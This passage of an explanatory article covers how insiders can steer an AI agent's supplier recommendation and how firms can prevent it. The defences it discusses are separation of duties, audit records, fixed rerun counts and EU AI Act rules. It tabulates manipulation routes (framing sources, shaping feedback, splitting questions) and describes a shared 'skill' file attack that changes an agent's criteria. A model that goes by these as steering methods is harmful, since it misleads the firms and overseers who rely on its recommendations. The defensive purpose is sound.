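The results for the "AI tool" label may matter more to an auditor. Managers with that label scored only 0.48 across all the firms, although they knew their job was to find errors. Those errors were in the documents in front of them, whereas a steered recommendation may contain no error.

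Adding more reviewers isn't an obvious remedy. When another review was free, 98% of the control group asked for one, and a manager who expects a colleague to check may read less closely. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a firm where people ask why "Kevin", an AI agent, made a mistake. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles advises giving every agent a named owner who answers for what it does. Her co-author Matthew Kropp says firms can still give their agents names if they manage the change in behaviour that follows (quoted by Rogelberg, 2026, in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

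### Dividing the work between people

spinellis.gr's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* likens delegating to an AI agent to delegating to people, and firms have long experience of what goes wrong there. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. He also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, so nobody independent was checking them. Separation of duties means giving such jobs to different people.

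The firm can divide the work on the payroll decision among different people. The employee lists what the payroll department needs, and a colleague from another department turns the list into sub-questions. A purchasing officer chooses the sources. A payroll specialist with no favourite supplier rates the agent's work and approves any notes in its memory. The finance director approves the recommendation.

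The table shows how someone who favours Cedar could use any two of these roles.

| Roles held by one person | What that person could do | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Question and sources | Ask mainly about features that Cedar's documents cover well | Task decomposition and data framing |
| Question and feedback | Reward reports that stress certificates, then make certificates a separate criterion | Feedback shaping and task decomposition |
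| Question and approval | Require a starting date that only Cedar can meet, then sign | Task decomposition |
| Sources and feedback | Supply articles from a friendly publication and save a note that the firm trusts it | Data framing and feedback shaping |
| Sources and approval | Leave out the critical reports, then sign | Data framing |
| Feedback and approval | Object until the agent chooses Cedar, then sign the last answer | Feedback shaping |

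Manipulation is still possible when roles are separated. A purchasing officer with only one role can leave out critical reports, but somebody else then handles the recommendation and has no reason to hide the gap. Approval combined with another role is the most dangerous combination, because nobody looks at the result after the manipulator.

Some people hold a role that nobody assigned to them. *A Finger on the Scale* (2026) describes an attack through a "skill", a shared file of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. The file changes the criteria the agent uses to compare candidates, while the question, the candidates and their order stay the same. Anyone who can edit such a file can in effect write the question, so the firm should restrict and log those edits. Similarly, if the firm trains its agent on approved reports, the finance director gives the agent feedback by approving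 each one, so someone else should choose which reports are used for training.

The software should enforce the roles where it can. The employee can propose sub-questions but not change them once the colleague has accepted them. Only the purchasing officer can attach files, and none of the four can edit the log. Giving the roles to four agents instead of four people wouldn't work as well, because one person may control all the agents, and agents built on the same model will share its preferences.

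### Collusion, cost and small teams

People in different roles can still collude, and if they share a manager who has made it clear that Cedar should win, they may steer the purchase without any agreement between them. If one employee in 50 were willing to steer a purchase, and willingness were independent, the chance that two chosen at random were both willing would be 1 in 2,500. A shared manager can make that chance higher, so it helps if the person who chooses the sources and the person who approves report to different managers. A log that none of the four people involved can alter lets an outsider reconstruct what happened even if they all colluded.

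Separation also costs time and expertise. For a cheap subscription that the firm can cancel next month, four people would be absurd.

A small team should separate approval from the other roles first. With two people, the finance director can write the criteria and the employee can find the sources. If the director also signs, each person holds two roles, but the director is the overseer and should be the one setting the criteria. The employee should not also be the only person giving the agent feedback. An owner who works alone faces no insider risk, but sellers and strangers can still influence the agent. For a large contract, the owner could pay an accountant to search for evidence independently.

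### What the approver should see

The finance director needs more than the agent's write-up, because a summary can change a reader's mind. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. The researchers picked summaries that drastically changed the tone, so a typical summary would have less effect. But an approver who reads only the summary can't tell whether it has changed the tone that much.

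A one-page record for the payroll decision could look like this.

| Entry | Payroll example | What the finance director checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | "Which payroll supplier should we choose?" | Whether the write-up answers it |
| Sub-questions and combining rule | Cost, late payrolls, security and support, with weights dated 1 September | Who wrote them, and whether anyone changed them after seeing results |
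| Sources used | Fourteen documents, with links to the passages that decided the result | Whether each supplier has the same items |
| Sources rejected | Nine documents, including two critical reviews of Cedar marked "out of date" | Whether the same reason excluded old reviews of Alder and Birch |
| Active memories and instructions | Payslips in French and Dutch; a shared file on comparing suppliers | Who wrote each one and when |
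| Test results | Cedar won 17 of 20 unchanged runs, 16 of 20 with the documents shuffled, and 9 of 20 with the two reviews restored | Whether any change mattered more than chance |

The record should also name the person in each role, show the agent's first answer if someone objected to it, and list earlier recommendations that serve the same purpose, in case someone has split one purchase into several. Ordinary software should fill in the record from the logs, since an agent's own account could repeat the slant in its recommendation.

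People are also more likely to use a short record. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which tiny differences in people's ability to check AI output lead to sharply different behaviour. In the model, some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without any behavioural bias. If that is right, telling approvers to be vigilant will achieve less than making each check quick, for example by linking to the page with Cedar's price.

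### Approving, rerunning or rejecting

The finance director can approve if the record is complete, someone without a stake in the result set the criteria in advance, and independent sources confirm the claims that decided the result. If the auditor ran tests, shuffling the documents or standardising the wording should have changed the recommendation no more than chance would.

A clean result from an automatic scanner isn't enough reason to approve a recommendation. In the experiments in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), a checking agent caught every injected instruction but only about half of the contradictory passages, a fifth of the subtle manipulations and none of the cases where someone had swapped one name for another. Each test included just 15 manipulated samples, so these rates are rough.

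Rerunning the agent makes sense when someone can fix a specific fault. In the example, the finance director finds that the agent rejected two reviews of Cedar but read reviews of Alder and Birch from the same year. The reason for leaving out the Cedar reviews doesn't hold, so the purchasing officer restores them and the agent answers again.

The firm has to fix the number of reruns beforehand and keep every result. If an agent picks Cedar only 30% of the time, someone who can run it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer that recommends Cedar, and could then forward only that answer.

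The finance director should reject the recommendation if the record has gaps that nobody can fill, if someone has altered it, or if the repaired runs don't favour any supplier. With the two reviews restored, Cedar won only 9 of 20 runs, so the agent has no clear answer. The finance director has to decide what matters most or ask for better evidence. Rejecting the recommendation doesn't rule out Cedar, which may still be the best supplier and may know nothing about what the employee did.

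How much checking is worthwhile depends on what a bad choice would cost. If a share *p* of recommendations is steered, a check catches a share *d* of those, and acting on a steered recommendation loses the firm an amount *L*, a check that costs *c* pays for itself when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

For example, if *p* is 2%, *d* is 50% and the check costs €400, checking is worthwhile when a bad choice would lose more than €40,000. The loss could be far more than the contract price if a cheap payroll system pays 250 people late, but it might be small even for an expensive system if the contract has a free exit clause. Nobody knows *p* for a particular firm, so the result is only a guide. It probably understates the value of checking, because the same check also catches honest mistakes.

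For a small, reversible purchase, the approver can read the record and open the one or two sources that determined the result. For a contract that is costly to leave, it is worth separating all four roles, running the full set of tests and having a second person search for evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III or is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. According to National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that compares payroll suppliers probably falls outside both categories, but one that ranks job applicants would fall under Annex III.

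Articles 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Most systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

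Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*). The passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

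Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discuss how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. The experiment with ALEX-3 supports their point about context, since the employer decides whether to put an agent on the organisation chart.

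Article 14 comes closest to separation of duties in its rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Both people check the result, but neither has to ask who framed the question or chose the evidence.

Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) and inputs designed to make a model err. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience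 Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

| Technique | Closest rule | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback shaping | Article 15 on data poisoning and feedback loops | Whether a saved note counts as training data, or makes an agent a system that continues to learn |
| Data framing | Article 15 on inputs designed to cause mistakes | Whether a true but one-sided document is such an input |
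| Task decomposition | Article 14's general requirement for effective oversight | Whether it covers the choice of sub-questions or their order at all |

Article 26 gives some protection against data framing. An organisation that controls a high-risk system's input data must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Supplying only the four favourable reviews out of ten would not meet that requirement.

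The Act doesn't clearly cover task decomposition. Article 15 protects systems against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but an employee who has the agent compare Alder with Birch before Cedar is authorised to use it and doesn't exploit a security flaw. An overseer watching for anomalies would see none, because the agent would be working as designed. Even a firm with a high-risk system would therefore need its own rule about who divides a question into tasks.
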